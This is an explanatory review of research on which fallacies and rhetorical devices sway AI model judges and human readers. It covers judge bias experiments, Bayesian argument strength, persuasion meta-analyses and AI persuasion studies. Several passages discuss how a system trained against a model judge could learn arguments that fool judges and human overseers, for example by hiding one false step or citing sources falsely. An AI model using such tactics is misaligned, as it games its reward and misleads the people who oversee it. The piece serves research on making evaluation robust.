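# Which misleading arguments fool AI judges, and whether they also fool people

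## What it means for an argument to fool a judge

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text how to produce more of it. Developers first used these models to write answers, and now also use them to evaluate answers, many of which other models wrote. A model judge is a language model asked to score an answer, choose between answers or decide a dispute. Like a person, it can get a question wrong because it lacks knowledge or because somebody argued well for a false claim. Since Aristotle, philosophers have catalogued the arguments that mislead people in this second way, but researchers began studying their effect on model judges only a few years ago.

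### Model judges and why they stand in for people

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) prints a typical judgment in full. The researchers gave the judge, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5.5, a user's question ("How far are you from Paris?") and two answers. Answer A explained that an AI has no physical location. Answer B said it did not know the distance. The researchers told the judge to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, to ignore the order and length of the answers, and to end a short explanation with the letter of its choice. They also added a sentence claiming that 90% of people think B is better. Sonnet chose A and said that popularity does not measure accuracy.

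That format is called pairwise judging. The other common format is scoring, in which the judge gives a single answer a number. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Justice or Prejudice?* that context easily sways these scores when the judge has no reference answer for comparison.

The most obvious use of model judges is grading. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check model-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Developers also use model judges in training and in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, when a question has many good answers and no answer key. In one common training method, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores each one, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) studies this setup for open-ended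 tasks. Some developers instead use a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. Either way, training reinforces whatever raises the score. Researchers also have model judges evaluate debates, where two advocates argue for opposite answers, and consultancies, where one advocate argues for a single answer that may be wrong.

People could do all of this work, and used to do most of it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the switch to AI judges: that models are good proxies for human judgment, evaluate capably, scale, and are cheap. Cost is the easiest to check. Jain and colleagues needed about 200 hours of expert time to label the feedback of five models, whereas the five AI judges from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand judgments.

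The proxy assumption is weaker. Its main support is that model judges often agree with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with each other. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human standard is itself imprecise. Among researchers who had used a well-known set of human ratings of summaries, they found one team that gave its model judge no definition of "fluency" and another that wrote its own, with scales that had little in common with the original five-point one. More importantly here, agreement on ordinary answers is little evidence of agreement on answers that someone has written or selected to mislead. Adding a second model judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also cites a comparison of more than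 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

### Three kinds of misleading argument

A fallacy is an argument whose premises support its conclusion less than they appear to. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, used eight fallacies that are common in online comments. The examples below are invented, and all concern the same herbal tea.

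| Fallacy | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty generalization | The sample is too small | Two of my neighbours drank the tea and slept well, so it cures insomnia. |
| False dilemma | More options exist than the two on offer | Drink the tea or lie awake all night. |
| Slippery slope | Each step is less likely than the last | Skip the tea and you will sleep badly, miss work and lose your house. |
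| Appeal to authority | An expert's word is the only evidence | A famous doctor says the tea works, so it works. |
| Appeal to majority | Popularity takes the place of evidence | Most people here believe in the tea, so it works. |
| Appeal to nature | "Natural" takes the place of "good" | The tea is natural, so it is good for you. |
| Appeal to tradition | Age takes the place of evidence | Families have drunk it for two centuries, so it must work. |
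| Appeal to worse problems | An extreme case serves as the standard | You can't complain about the tea when some people have no water. |

Other studies add the ad hominem (attacking the speaker), false causality (concluding that one thing causes another because they occur together) and the circular claim (assuming the point to be proved). Several of these fallacies resemble reasonable arguments. For example, a doctor's opinion is some evidence about a tea, but it is a fallacy to treat that opinion as sufficient evidence.

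A rhetorical device is a feature of wording or presentation that may persuade without adding evidence. Examples include flattery ("a careful reader like you will see..."), a confident tone, emotional wording and length. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) took a circular claim, that being overweight shortens life because it is unhealthy, and had a model insert "sadly", "heartbreakingly" and "tragically", which left the reasoning just as circular. Lukassen and colleagues illustrate length with a padded answer to a sum about the price of a pen, which adds words like "boom" and "presto" but reaches the same result of one dollar. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests twelve features that can bias a judge, including length, an assertive tone, sycophancy and sentiment, and finds that even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remain highly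 susceptible to several.

The line between fallacies and devices is not always clear. A popular belief can be a fallacy when it serves as the premise of an argument, but it works as a device when a researcher pastes it beside a finished answer, as with the 90% sentence about Paris. Many fallacy datasets also list emotional appeal as a fallacy. Chen and colleagues sensibly disagree, because fear is justified if the house is burning.

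Some long arguments mislead in a different way, through one false step among many sound ones. The schoolroom proof that 2 = 1 is a short example. Let $a = b$, with neither equal to zero. Multiply both sides by $a$ to get $a^2 = ab$, then subtract $b^2$ to get $a^2 - b^2 = ab - b^2$. Factor both sides into $(a+b)(a-b) = b(a-b)$ and divide by $a-b$, which leaves $a + b = b$. Since $a = b$, this means $2b = b$, so $2 = 1$. Every step is valid except the division, because $a-b$ is zero. The proof contains no fallacy from the table, and its tone is neutral. To catch the error, a judge has to check the division, and in a long argument it may not check the false step. A judge that checks ten of forty steps at random has only a one in four chance of checking the single false one.

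Experiments on judges rarely use material like this. The closest test in Ye and colleagues' work is fallacy oversight, in which a model rewrites a correct solution so that the reasoning is nonsense but the final answer stays right. The nonsense is obvious, though, as in one rewritten solution to the pen problem that brings in unicorn horns and the riddle of the Sphinx. And because the final answer is still right, a judge that misses the flaw has not accepted a false conclusion.

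### Four outcomes that studies measure

"The argument fooled the judge" can describe at least four different results.

*Spotting the fallacy.* The judge reads an argument and reports whether it is fallacious, or which fallacy it commits.

*Rating the argument.* The judge says how convincing or how logical the argument is, usually from 1 to 5.

To measure how much an argument changes a judge's belief, the experimenter asks for the judge's opinion before and after the argument and takes the difference. The result can easily differ from a rating of how convincing the argument is, since a reader may call an argument convincing because she already agreed with it. Of two arguments, the one readers rate higher may change fewer minds.

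A judge *reaches a wrong verdict* when it accepts a false claim or picks the worse of two answers. This is the only outcome for which the experimenter must know the correct verdict to measure it, and it is the one that causes harm when the verdict is used as a grade or a training reward.

A judge that does well on one of these may do badly on another. In their definitions, Nahar and colleagues give the example that evolution is true because Richard Dawkins, an evolutionary biologist, says so. This is an appeal to authority, but its conclusion is true. A judge that flags the fallacy and therefore rejects evolution has passed the detection test but reached the wrong verdict.

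Chen and colleagues measured two of the outcomes, fallacy detection and convincingness, in the same readers. They collected three readers' responses to each of 1,000 fallacious arguments, 200 in their original form and 800 with emotional wording added by a model. Readers were worse at naming the fallacy in the emotional versions. Their F1, a score between 0 and 1 that drops when readers miss a fallacy or pick the wrong one, fell from 0.56 to about 0.48, a relative loss of 14.5%. Yet they rated the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing. Whether the wording appears harmful therefore depends on which outcome is measured. The ratings may have changed so little partly because the arguments were unconvincing to begin with, as 59% of all ratings were the lowest possible.

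Something similar happens with models. Sonnet's remark about popularity in the Paris example shows that it can recognize an appeal to the majority and set it aside. But across the whole test, Lukassen and colleagues found that a claimed majority still changed about 6 of every 100 Sonnet verdicts, beyond the changes that came from asking twice.

### The device effect and discrimination

To find out what a device does, an experimenter has to hold the rest of the argument fixed. The device effect is the change in how often a judge accepts a false claim when someone adds the device and alters nothing else:

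$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{false claim, device}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{false claim, no device})$$

The condition "alters nothing else" is hard to meet. Chen and colleagues checked a sample of their models' emotional rewrites and found that only 89% preserved the original reasoning. Lukassen and colleagues warn that rewriting an answer in an angry or cheerful tone may also make it less clear, which would give the judge a good reason to mark it down.

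Even a clean device effect doesn't show whether the same device also changes how the judge treats true claims. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Accepts false claims | Accepts true claims | Gap | Correct verdicts if half the claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 70% |
| Device A | 45% | 85% | 40 points | 70% |
| Device B | 45% | 70% | 25 points | 62.5% |

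Both devices have a device effect of 15 percentage points. Device A makes the judge accept both true and false claims more often, but the judge still separates them as well as it did before. Device B raises acceptance of false claims only, so the judge has lost some of its ability to tell true claims from false ones. This ability is called discrimination, and its simplest measure is the gap between the acceptance rates for true and false claims.

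Leniency can make a judge less accurate. If nine claims in ten are false, as they might be when their author is trying to deceive, Device A cuts the share of correct verdicts from 70% to 58%. If nine in ten are true, the same device raises the share to 82%, and the judge appears to have improved.

Jain and colleagues describe roughly this trap. Most of the model judges they tested, from 2024 and 2025, accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback on student programs but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so overall accuracy looked fine. A judge with exactly those two rates would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that approved everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge, caught 53.5% of the invalid items and wrongly rejected about one valid item in six. Even so, its acceptance rate was 37 percentage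 points higher for valid feedback than for invalid feedback, compared with 21 points for the hypothetical judge.

Nahar and colleagues found an effect similar to Device B in people. Their participants rated the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Without an author label, fallacious comments averaged 2.40 and sound ones about 3.8. Labelling the comments as human-written raised the fallacious ones to 3.35 but hardly changed the sound ones. This is worrying because the gap shrank from about 1.4 points to half a point, although these are ratings rather than verdicts. Chen and colleagues could not have detected such a change because their study included only fallacious arguments. Their readers labelled 91% of the originals and 86% of the emotional versions as fallacious. That drop could equally reflect general leniency or a reduced ability to tell fallacious arguments from sound ones.

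A device can also make judges less likely to choose the answer that contains it. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to answers, including one that credited Nelson Mandela with a remark about birds leaving the nest. Adding a citation to the worse of two answers made the median 2026 model judge choose that answer 22 percentage points less often, and adding one to the better answer made the judge choose it 36 points less often. The judges were reacting against the citation in both cases, perhaps with reason, given how odd some of the citations were. If the experiment had added citations only to the worse answers, citations would have appeared to make the judges more accurate.

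All of this applies to both people and model judges, so we can measure both in the same way and answer two questions. Do the same forms of argument fool both kinds of judge, or do some raise a model's score without persuading people? And if a system learns to convince one kind of judge, will it also find the other's weaknesses? The second question matters most when a system trains against a model judge and the winning arguments then go to a human overseer, who has to catch the system's errors or decide what it is rewarded for.

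## Experiments on people: which fallacies they accept

How convincing people find a fallacy depends on what it is about and who is making it, even when its form stays the same. For example, *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) contrasts two versions of the argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. In one, a speaker concludes that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. In the other, a speaker concludes that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects. The first argument seems silly, but scientists regularly use the second kind.

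### A Bayesian account of argument strength

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, explain such differences with Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. On their account an argument consists of a conclusion and some evidence for it. The rule is easiest to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(\neg h \mid e)} = \frac{P(h)}{P(\neg h)} \times \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \neg h)}$$

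Here $h$ is the conclusion and $e$ is the evidence. The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that the conclusion is true once the listener has heard the argument. These equal the prior odds, which the listener held beforehand, times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true, divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally likely either way, so the argument should not change the listener's odds.

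Suppose a listener thinks a new drug is as likely to be safe as harmful, so the prior odds are 1. One small trial then finds no side effects. Such a trial would find none for 95% of safe drugs, but also for 80% of harmful ones, because it has too few patients to reveal most harms. (All these figures are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so the argument that the drug is safe because the trial found no side effects should raise the listener's confidence only slightly, from 50% to 54%.

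Now suppose that the same argument, "no side effects were found, so the drug is safe", rests on five larger trials, each of which would find none for 95% of safe drugs but only 40% of harmful ones. Each trial has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. If the trials are independent, the ratios multiply to about 76, and the listener should be 99% sure that the drug is safe. A more suspicious listener, who started out only 10% sure, should reach 12% after the small trial alone, or 89% after the five larger ones alone.

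It matters a great deal whether the trials are independent. If all five lasted a week and the drug takes a year to do harm, all of them would miss the harm, and the last four would add almost nothing to the first.

The argument that ghosts exist, since nobody has disproved them, fails because nobody could have disproved them even if there were none. The lack of a disproof is about equally likely whether or not ghosts exist, and most listeners already think ghosts are unlikely. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, therefore call the textbook examples weak rather than unsound.

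The same arithmetic shows why finding something is usually stronger evidence than failing to find it. If one of the larger trials finds no side effects, the undecided listener should be 70% sure that the drug is safe. If it does find them, the likelihood ratio in favour of harm is 0.60/0.05, or 12, and the listener should be 92% sure that the drug is harmful.

### How people rated the arguments

People's ratings mostly move in the directions the theorem predicts. In the 2005 study, Hahn and colleagues gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues in which one character tried to convince another of a claim, such as that privatizing public transport is beneficial. Participants rated how convinced the listener should now be, from 0 to 10. Arguments that cited a reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, while those that cited a poor one, such as passers-by in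 a television interview, averaged 3.21. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. The listener's prior belief mattered least, with averages of 4.47 when he was already "fairly convinced" and 4.32 when he only "sort of believed" the claim, perhaps because the two phrases are so similar in meaning. In the earlier work by Oaksford and Hahn, people also responded to whether the evidence came from one test or fifty.

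A second experiment in the 2005 study tested the form of the ghost argument, concluding that something exists because its existence hasn't been denied. Across four topics, 72 students rated such arguments 3.36 out of 10 on average. But the average was 6.16 when the argument was that a book is on the library shelf because the catalogue doesn't list it as absent. The researchers attribute the difference to how complete the records are. If a colleague organizing a picnic says "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming", that is much better evidence that Smith is coming if everybody else has replied than if nobody has.

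Most of these predictions are weak tests of the theory, since almost any theory would predict that a research body convinces people more than passers-by do. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, tested a more specific prediction, that an unreliable source limits how much even excellent evidence can persuade people. For example, an email might report fifty experiments that found no side effects from a drug. Its reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the sender is reliable, and that an unreliable sender would make this claim half the time whether or not the drug is safe. Even if a reliable sender would report such results for every safe drug and for no harmful one, the likelihood ratio is only $(0.6 + 0.2)/0.2 = 4$. A reader who began at 50% should therefore be at most 80% confident that the drug is safe, however impressive the experiments sound.

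The researchers gave 97 students in their last years of school arguments of this kind. In the drug argument, the evidence was either one experiment or fifty, and the speaker had read about it in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Better evidence and a better source each raised the ratings, and together they raised them more than their separate effects would suggest. This interaction was in the predicted direction but statistically much weaker than either separate effect.

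An appeal to authority also requires the listener to decide how far to trust somebody's word. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, built a Bayesian model that includes both the expert's expertise and trustworthiness. In two experiments, people's ratings broadly matched the model's numerical predictions, which is a harder test than matching only their direction.

Slippery slope arguments recommend a decision, so their strength should depend on how bad the feared outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, compare the warning that legalizing cannabis will increase heroin use with the warning that it will increase listening to reggae. Even if both outcomes were equally likely, only the first would be much of a reason to keep the ban.

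In *The Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) gave 60 psychology students slippery slope arguments that varied in how likely and how bad the feared outcome was. One argument against legalizing voluntary euthanasia warned of either "medical murder" or hospital patients feeling that their lives were less worthwhile, and the scenario made that outcome seem either likely or unlikely. Students found the arguments more convincing when the outcome was more likely and when it was worse. Decision theory also predicts that likelihood and severity reinforce each other, but that effect was not statistically significant, and the researchers suspect that their sample was too small.

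They also tested whether a precedent can shift later decisions, as slippery slope arguments claim. Participants read about areas of Finland that could win protected status for having unusually many large animal species. One group learned that an area with 194 species had qualified, and the other that an area with 218 had. When asked whether an area with 179 species should also qualify, 11 of the 15 people in the first group said yes, and none of the 15 in the second did. Other participants rated the strength of the argument that protecting the first area would lead to protecting the one with 179 species. They rated it 4.0 when the first area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. The groups were small, but people found the slippery slope argument stronger in the case where the precedent did shift later decisions.

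In most of these experiments, participants rated how convinced somebody *should* be by an argument, rather than reporting whether it changed their own minds. In the 2009 paper, Hahn and colleagues cite evidence that mood, physical arousal and distraction all affect how persuasive a message is. They therefore ran a second experiment in which 120 undergraduates stated their own belief in the benefits of an energy drink before and after reading a message about it. The effect of the message's content again depended on its source.

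### Strong arguments and fair moves

A group at the University of Amsterdam instead asked people whether a move in a discussion is reasonable. Their theory, pragma-dialectics, treats argument as a procedure for resolving a disagreement, and a fallacy as a move that breaks one of the procedure's rules. For example, threats and personal insults break the rule that neither side may stop the other from stating or questioning an opinion.

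Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2011), in *The extended pragma-dialectical argumentation theory empirically interpreted*, summarize about 50 experiments on 24 types of fallacy, which their 2009 book *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* covers in detail. Participants read short dialogues and rated the last reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). These are some of the averages:

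| Type of move | Fallacious replies | Sound replies used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of physical violence | 2.04 | 5.64 |
| Argument from ignorance | 2.56 | 5.56 |
| Appeal to majority | 2.77 | 5.88 |
| Personal attack: insult | 2.91 | 5.29 |
| Slippery slope | 3.31 | 5.31 |
| Appeal to pity | 3.86 | 5.06 |
| Personal attack: hidden motive | 3.89 | 5.29 |
| Personal attack: "you too" | 4.45 | 5.29 |

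People distinguished fallacious replies from sound ones in every case except reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by showing that it leads to something absurd. Participants rated this sound form of argument only 4.39 and a fallacious imitation 3.92, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Participants rated insults as much less reasonable than "you too" replies, with attacks on motives in between. This order held in all eight replications, including ones in Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia. In one insult, a speaker says a Ford drives well, and the reply is that he doesn't know the first thing about cars. In an attack on motives, a speaker recommends a contractor for repairing dikes, and the reply is that his father-in-law owns the company. In a "you too" reply, a speaker criticizes a colleague's statistics, and the colleague answers that the speaker's own are no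 better. On average, participants rated "you too" replies as slightly reasonable, but they consistently judged them unreasonable in scientific discussions.

In the first of these experiments, described in *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998), 92 secondary-school pupils rated 48 dialogues. They were told to assume that both speakers were telling the truth. In one dialogue, the first speaker recommends a company because no other contractor in the Netherlands could handle the job, and the second replies that the first speaker's father-in-law owns it. Since the pupils were to take this as true, a Bayesian listener in their position should trust the recommendation less, but the reply doesn't address the reason the first speaker gave.

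The Cardiff and Amsterdam programs can reach different verdicts on the same sentence without contradicting each other, because Cardiff researchers study how much an argument should change a listener's mind, while Amsterdam researchers study whether a move helps to settle the disagreement on its merits. Someone who cites a single small trial and answers every question about it is arguing fairly, but the argument is still weak. In the 2006 paper, Hahn and Oaksford see the two standards as complementary, since silencing an opponent is unfair and may also keep the strongest argument from being heard. Strength matters more directly for a judge that has to decide which answer is true.

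The choice of material explains another apparent conflict. Participants in the Amsterdam project rated arguments from ignorance at 2.56 out of 7, but the Cardiff students gave the library version 6.16 out of 10. The Amsterdam researchers deliberately wrote clear-cut fallacies, while the Cardiff researchers looked for cases where the same form of argument might be acceptable.

That choice also limits what the Amsterdam results can show about being misled. Garssen (2008), in *Seemingly unreasonable Ad hominem fallacies and legitimate personal attacks*, stresses that the project did not study whether people recognize fallacies. People condemn an obvious insult when a researcher asks about it, but he thinks listeners often miss such attacks in real arguments. He suggests this is because insults resemble legitimate questions. If a speaker relies on his own expertise, it is fair to reply that he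 knows nothing about the field. Garssen cites a Dutch lawyer who dismissed a critic on television as a "quizmaster" and pseudo-journalist who knew nothing about such cases. The critic had never claimed legal expertise, but neither the interviewer nor later commentators objected. This is one anecdote, and Garssen presents his explanation as a starting point for experiments.

### Spotting a fallacy

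Researchers have little evidence on how well people identify the fallacies in the datasets they use to test language models. When Chen and colleagues ran their emotional framing study in 2025, they knew of only one earlier human evaluation, which covered 20 examples. The participants in their study had at least a technical or community college degree but no special training in logic. On a warm-up quiz of five simple examples, they got an average of 3.81 right, compared with about 0.83 expected from guessing.

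In the main task, each reader labelled 50 short arguments as one of five fallacies or as "none". The options were hasty generalization, ad hominem, appeal to majority, false causality and circular claim. F1, the researchers' measure of performance, combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a reader's "circular" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the circular arguments that the reader labels "circular". If there are 40 circular arguments and a reader applies the label 20 times, 15 of them correctly, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.375. F1 is their harmonic mean:

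$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.375}{0.75 + 0.375} = 0.5$$

F1 is low unless precision and recall are both high, so a reader can't score well by using one label for everything. The researchers took the majority label for each argument and averaged F1 across the fallacy types. The readers scored 0.56 on the original arguments, which is low for examples from educational websites about fallacies. Some of the errors are harmless, because a reader who mistakes a hasty generalization for false causality has still noticed that something is wrong.

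The language models added emotion to these arguments without changing the reasoning, by inserting emotionally loaded words, a sentence of vivid imagery, or a personal story. One original argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. A model added a sentence about their little bodies "twisting and turning with pure delight".

F1 fell by 14.5% on average, and it fell the most, to 0.38, with loaded words written by the model Qwen3-32B. Performance fell less when the model added more text. Chen and colleagues suggest that imagery and stories leave the original argument visible, while loaded words are mixed into it. This can't be the whole explanation, because F1 averaged 0.47 for stories, as low as for loaded words, and 0.51 for imagery.

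Readers' F1 seemed to vary with the emotion they reported feeling most strongly. It was 0.53 for enjoyment, 0.44 for no particular emotion, 0.34 for sadness and 0.28 for fear. The difference between fear and no emotion was statistically significant, while the difference between sadness and no emotion narrowly missed the usual threshold. Readers also found arguments that evoked enjoyment, sadness or fear more convincing than average, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues propose that fear and sadness weaken scrutiny, whereas enjoyment makes people more open to a claim without making its flaws harder to see.

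That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. The models often failed to produce the emotion the researchers requested, so the analysis relies on what readers said they felt. Fear was the rarest of these emotions, and a reader who already believes a warning has more reason to be afraid of it. Cause and effect are also unclear in another result. Readers rated arguments about 0.9 standard deviations more convincing than average when they saw no fallacy in them, but being convinced may have stopped them from looking for one.

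### When accepting a fallacy is reasonable

Counting every accepted "fallacy" as an error would be a mistake when comparing people with model judges. By that standard, a student who trusts fifty experiments reported in *Science* that found no harm has been fooled. The standard would also give the best score to a judge that rejected every argument from ignorance, even though such a judge could never conclude that a drug is safe, because the evidence for safety comes from trials that looked for harm and didn't find it.

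A better test keeps the form of the argument fixed and varies the evidence, to measure how well a judge tells strong arguments from weak ones. Suppose half of the arguments from ignorance in such a test have good evidence behind them. A judge that accepts 80% of those and 20% of the others accepts half of the supposed fallacies overall, about as many as a judge that tosses a coin, but it is far better at telling the strong arguments from the weak ones.

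The right response also depends on who chose the argument. A mention of *Science* is good evidence when speakers mostly report honestly what they have read. But an author whose only aim is to convince the judge can cite the journal just as easily for a false claim. If the judge can't check the reference, the mention has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Such an author can exploit the trust that was reasonable in the Cardiff experiments, whether the judge is a person or a model.

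## Experiments on people: how much rhetorical devices add

A speaker can also change how an argument is presented without changing the argument itself, for example by adding a metaphor or a joke. Researchers have run more than a thousand experiments on such changes, and most of the changes make little difference on average.

### Average effects and the next message

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, collected 30 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier experiments. Each meta-analysis covered one design choice, such as whether to tell a story, and drew on experiments that compared two versions of a message. They left out meta-analyses with fewer than ten results and reanalysed the rest with a single method. The collection covers 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants.

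They express the difference between two versions as a correlation, $r$, which is zero when both persuade equally well. If half of all participants end up accepting a claim, an $r$ of 0.10 means that 55% accept it after the better version and 45% after the other. The median across the 30 choices was 0.10. These are some of the results:

| Change to the message | Average $r$ | 95% prediction interval |
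|---|---|---|
| More intense language | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.23 |
| Rhetorical questions instead of statements | 0.06 | −0.10 to 0.22 |
| A story | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Metaphor | 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.25 |
| A stronger threat | 0.10 | −0.40 to 0.55 |
| Humor | 0.12 | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| Vivid wording | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| Stronger arguments | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More evidence | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

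The prediction interval is the range in which the effect will probably fall the next time someone makes the same change to a different message. People often confuse it with the confidence interval, which only shows how precisely the average is known. For stronger threats the confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18, so they very probably help on average. But the prediction interval runs from −0.40 to 0.55, so the next one could easily backfire. The usual formula shows why the two differ:

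$$M \pm t\sqrt{SE^2 + \tau^2}$$

Here $M$ is the average effect, $SE$ is its standard error, $t$ is a multiplier close to 2, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. The confidence interval leaves out $\tau$. Adding studies reduces $SE$ but not $\tau$, because messages and audiences differ.

Of the 30 prediction intervals, 28 include both positive and negative effects. The exceptions are providing more evidence and "disrupt-then-reframe", a sales technique that briefly confuses the listener with odd wording before presenting the offer in a better light. That technique has the highest average effect, 0.29, but only 1,106 people took part in the experiments on it. When O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at effects for one type of audience or message at a time, 90 of 93 intervals still included both positive and negative values.

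Any ranking of devices by their effect on people is therefore unstable. Vivid wording has twice the average effect of metaphor, but if the effects are normally distributed, the intervals imply that a metaphor in one message would still help more than vivid wording in another about a third of the time. Many of the experiments were also too small to rank devices. The median sample was 161 people, whereas an experiment needs about 780 to have an 80% chance of detecting an $r$ of 0.10. Most experiments used only one message for each version. To find out whether people and model judges fall for different devices, researchers would need to show both the same messages, with many examples of each device, rather than compare a model's results with a published ranking for people.

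These experiments also measured beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behavior, often on matters such as exercise or voting that have no single correct answer. They show which version persuades more people, but not which leads more people to a wrong verdict.

### Repetition, technical language and confidence

Experiments on repetition come closer to measuring wrong verdicts, because participants judge whether statements are true. In a typical experiment, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate those statements along with new ones, and tend to rate the repeated ones as truer. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. A common explanation is that familiar sentences are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

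*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeating a statement raised its truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The increase was 0.33 for false statements and 0.46 for true ones, but the difference was not significant. Repetition therefore seems to make people more accepting of statements in general, without much change in how well they tell true ones from false ones.

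The effect was 0.47 when people simply read a statement when they first saw it, but 0.10, and not clearly different from zero, when they had to judge its truth straight away. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, likewise found no effect when people focused on accuracy, whether they saw a lot of advertising or a little. This protection may last only about two days, according to evidence cited in the 2026 meta-analysis. General warnings that some statements might be false made no significant difference, but signs that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average. Someone who checks each claim as it appears should therefore be fairly safe from repetition, but someone who skims a long report and judges its claims a week later may not be.

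Irrelevant scientific language has a smaller and more uncertain effect. In the best-known experiments, by the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues, participants rated how satisfying they found good and bad explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones only restated it. The researchers added neuroscience that explained nothing to some explanations of each kind. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (2024) found that the extra neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. Across about sixty experiments, the effect is small and varies a good deal, and it is stronger when people rate their satisfaction than when they rate how convincing something is or give a jury's verdict.

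Technical vocabulary may not be what impresses people. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, 322 people judged explanations with and without irrelevant neuroscience, and they also found longer explanations more satisfying. Jargon such as "fMRI imaging" had no more effect than plain words such as "brain scans". Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) concluded in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* that a picture of a brain has little or no influence on how credible people find the accompanying text. They had tried and failed to build on an earlier study that found such an effect, and then repeated that study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people.

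The evidence for confident wording is weaker still. The closest thing to it in O'Keefe and Hoeken's collection is intense language, which had an average $r$ of only 0.02 across 15 studies. Intensity is not quite the same as confidence, though, since "this might be catastrophic" is both intense and hedged. *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (Martel, Mosleh and Rand, 2021) found that the style of corrections to misinformation on social media made minimal difference, though some researchers recommend polite, hedged corrections and others recommend direct ones.

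An earlier experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues suggested that emphatic wording partly explained why a language model persuaded people better than paid human persuaders did. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found instead that AI persuaders used fewer emphatic words than human ones but were still more persuasive, and that adjusting for such words did not reduce the AI's advantage. But the AI persuaders also hedged less, so they may still have sounded more certain.

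### Packing a conversation with facts

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that the number of factual claims matters more than their wording. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that argued for it. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

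The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions. The basic one was to be as persuasive as possible. The others were to present facts and evidence, tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, point to what other people believe, ask about the participant's views before arguing, argue in the style of a parliamentary debate, or mix strategies freely. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and asking about the participant's views first did worse than the basic instruction.

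GPT-4o then picked out 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version with web search scored their accuracy. Both the counts and the scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion among all conditions.

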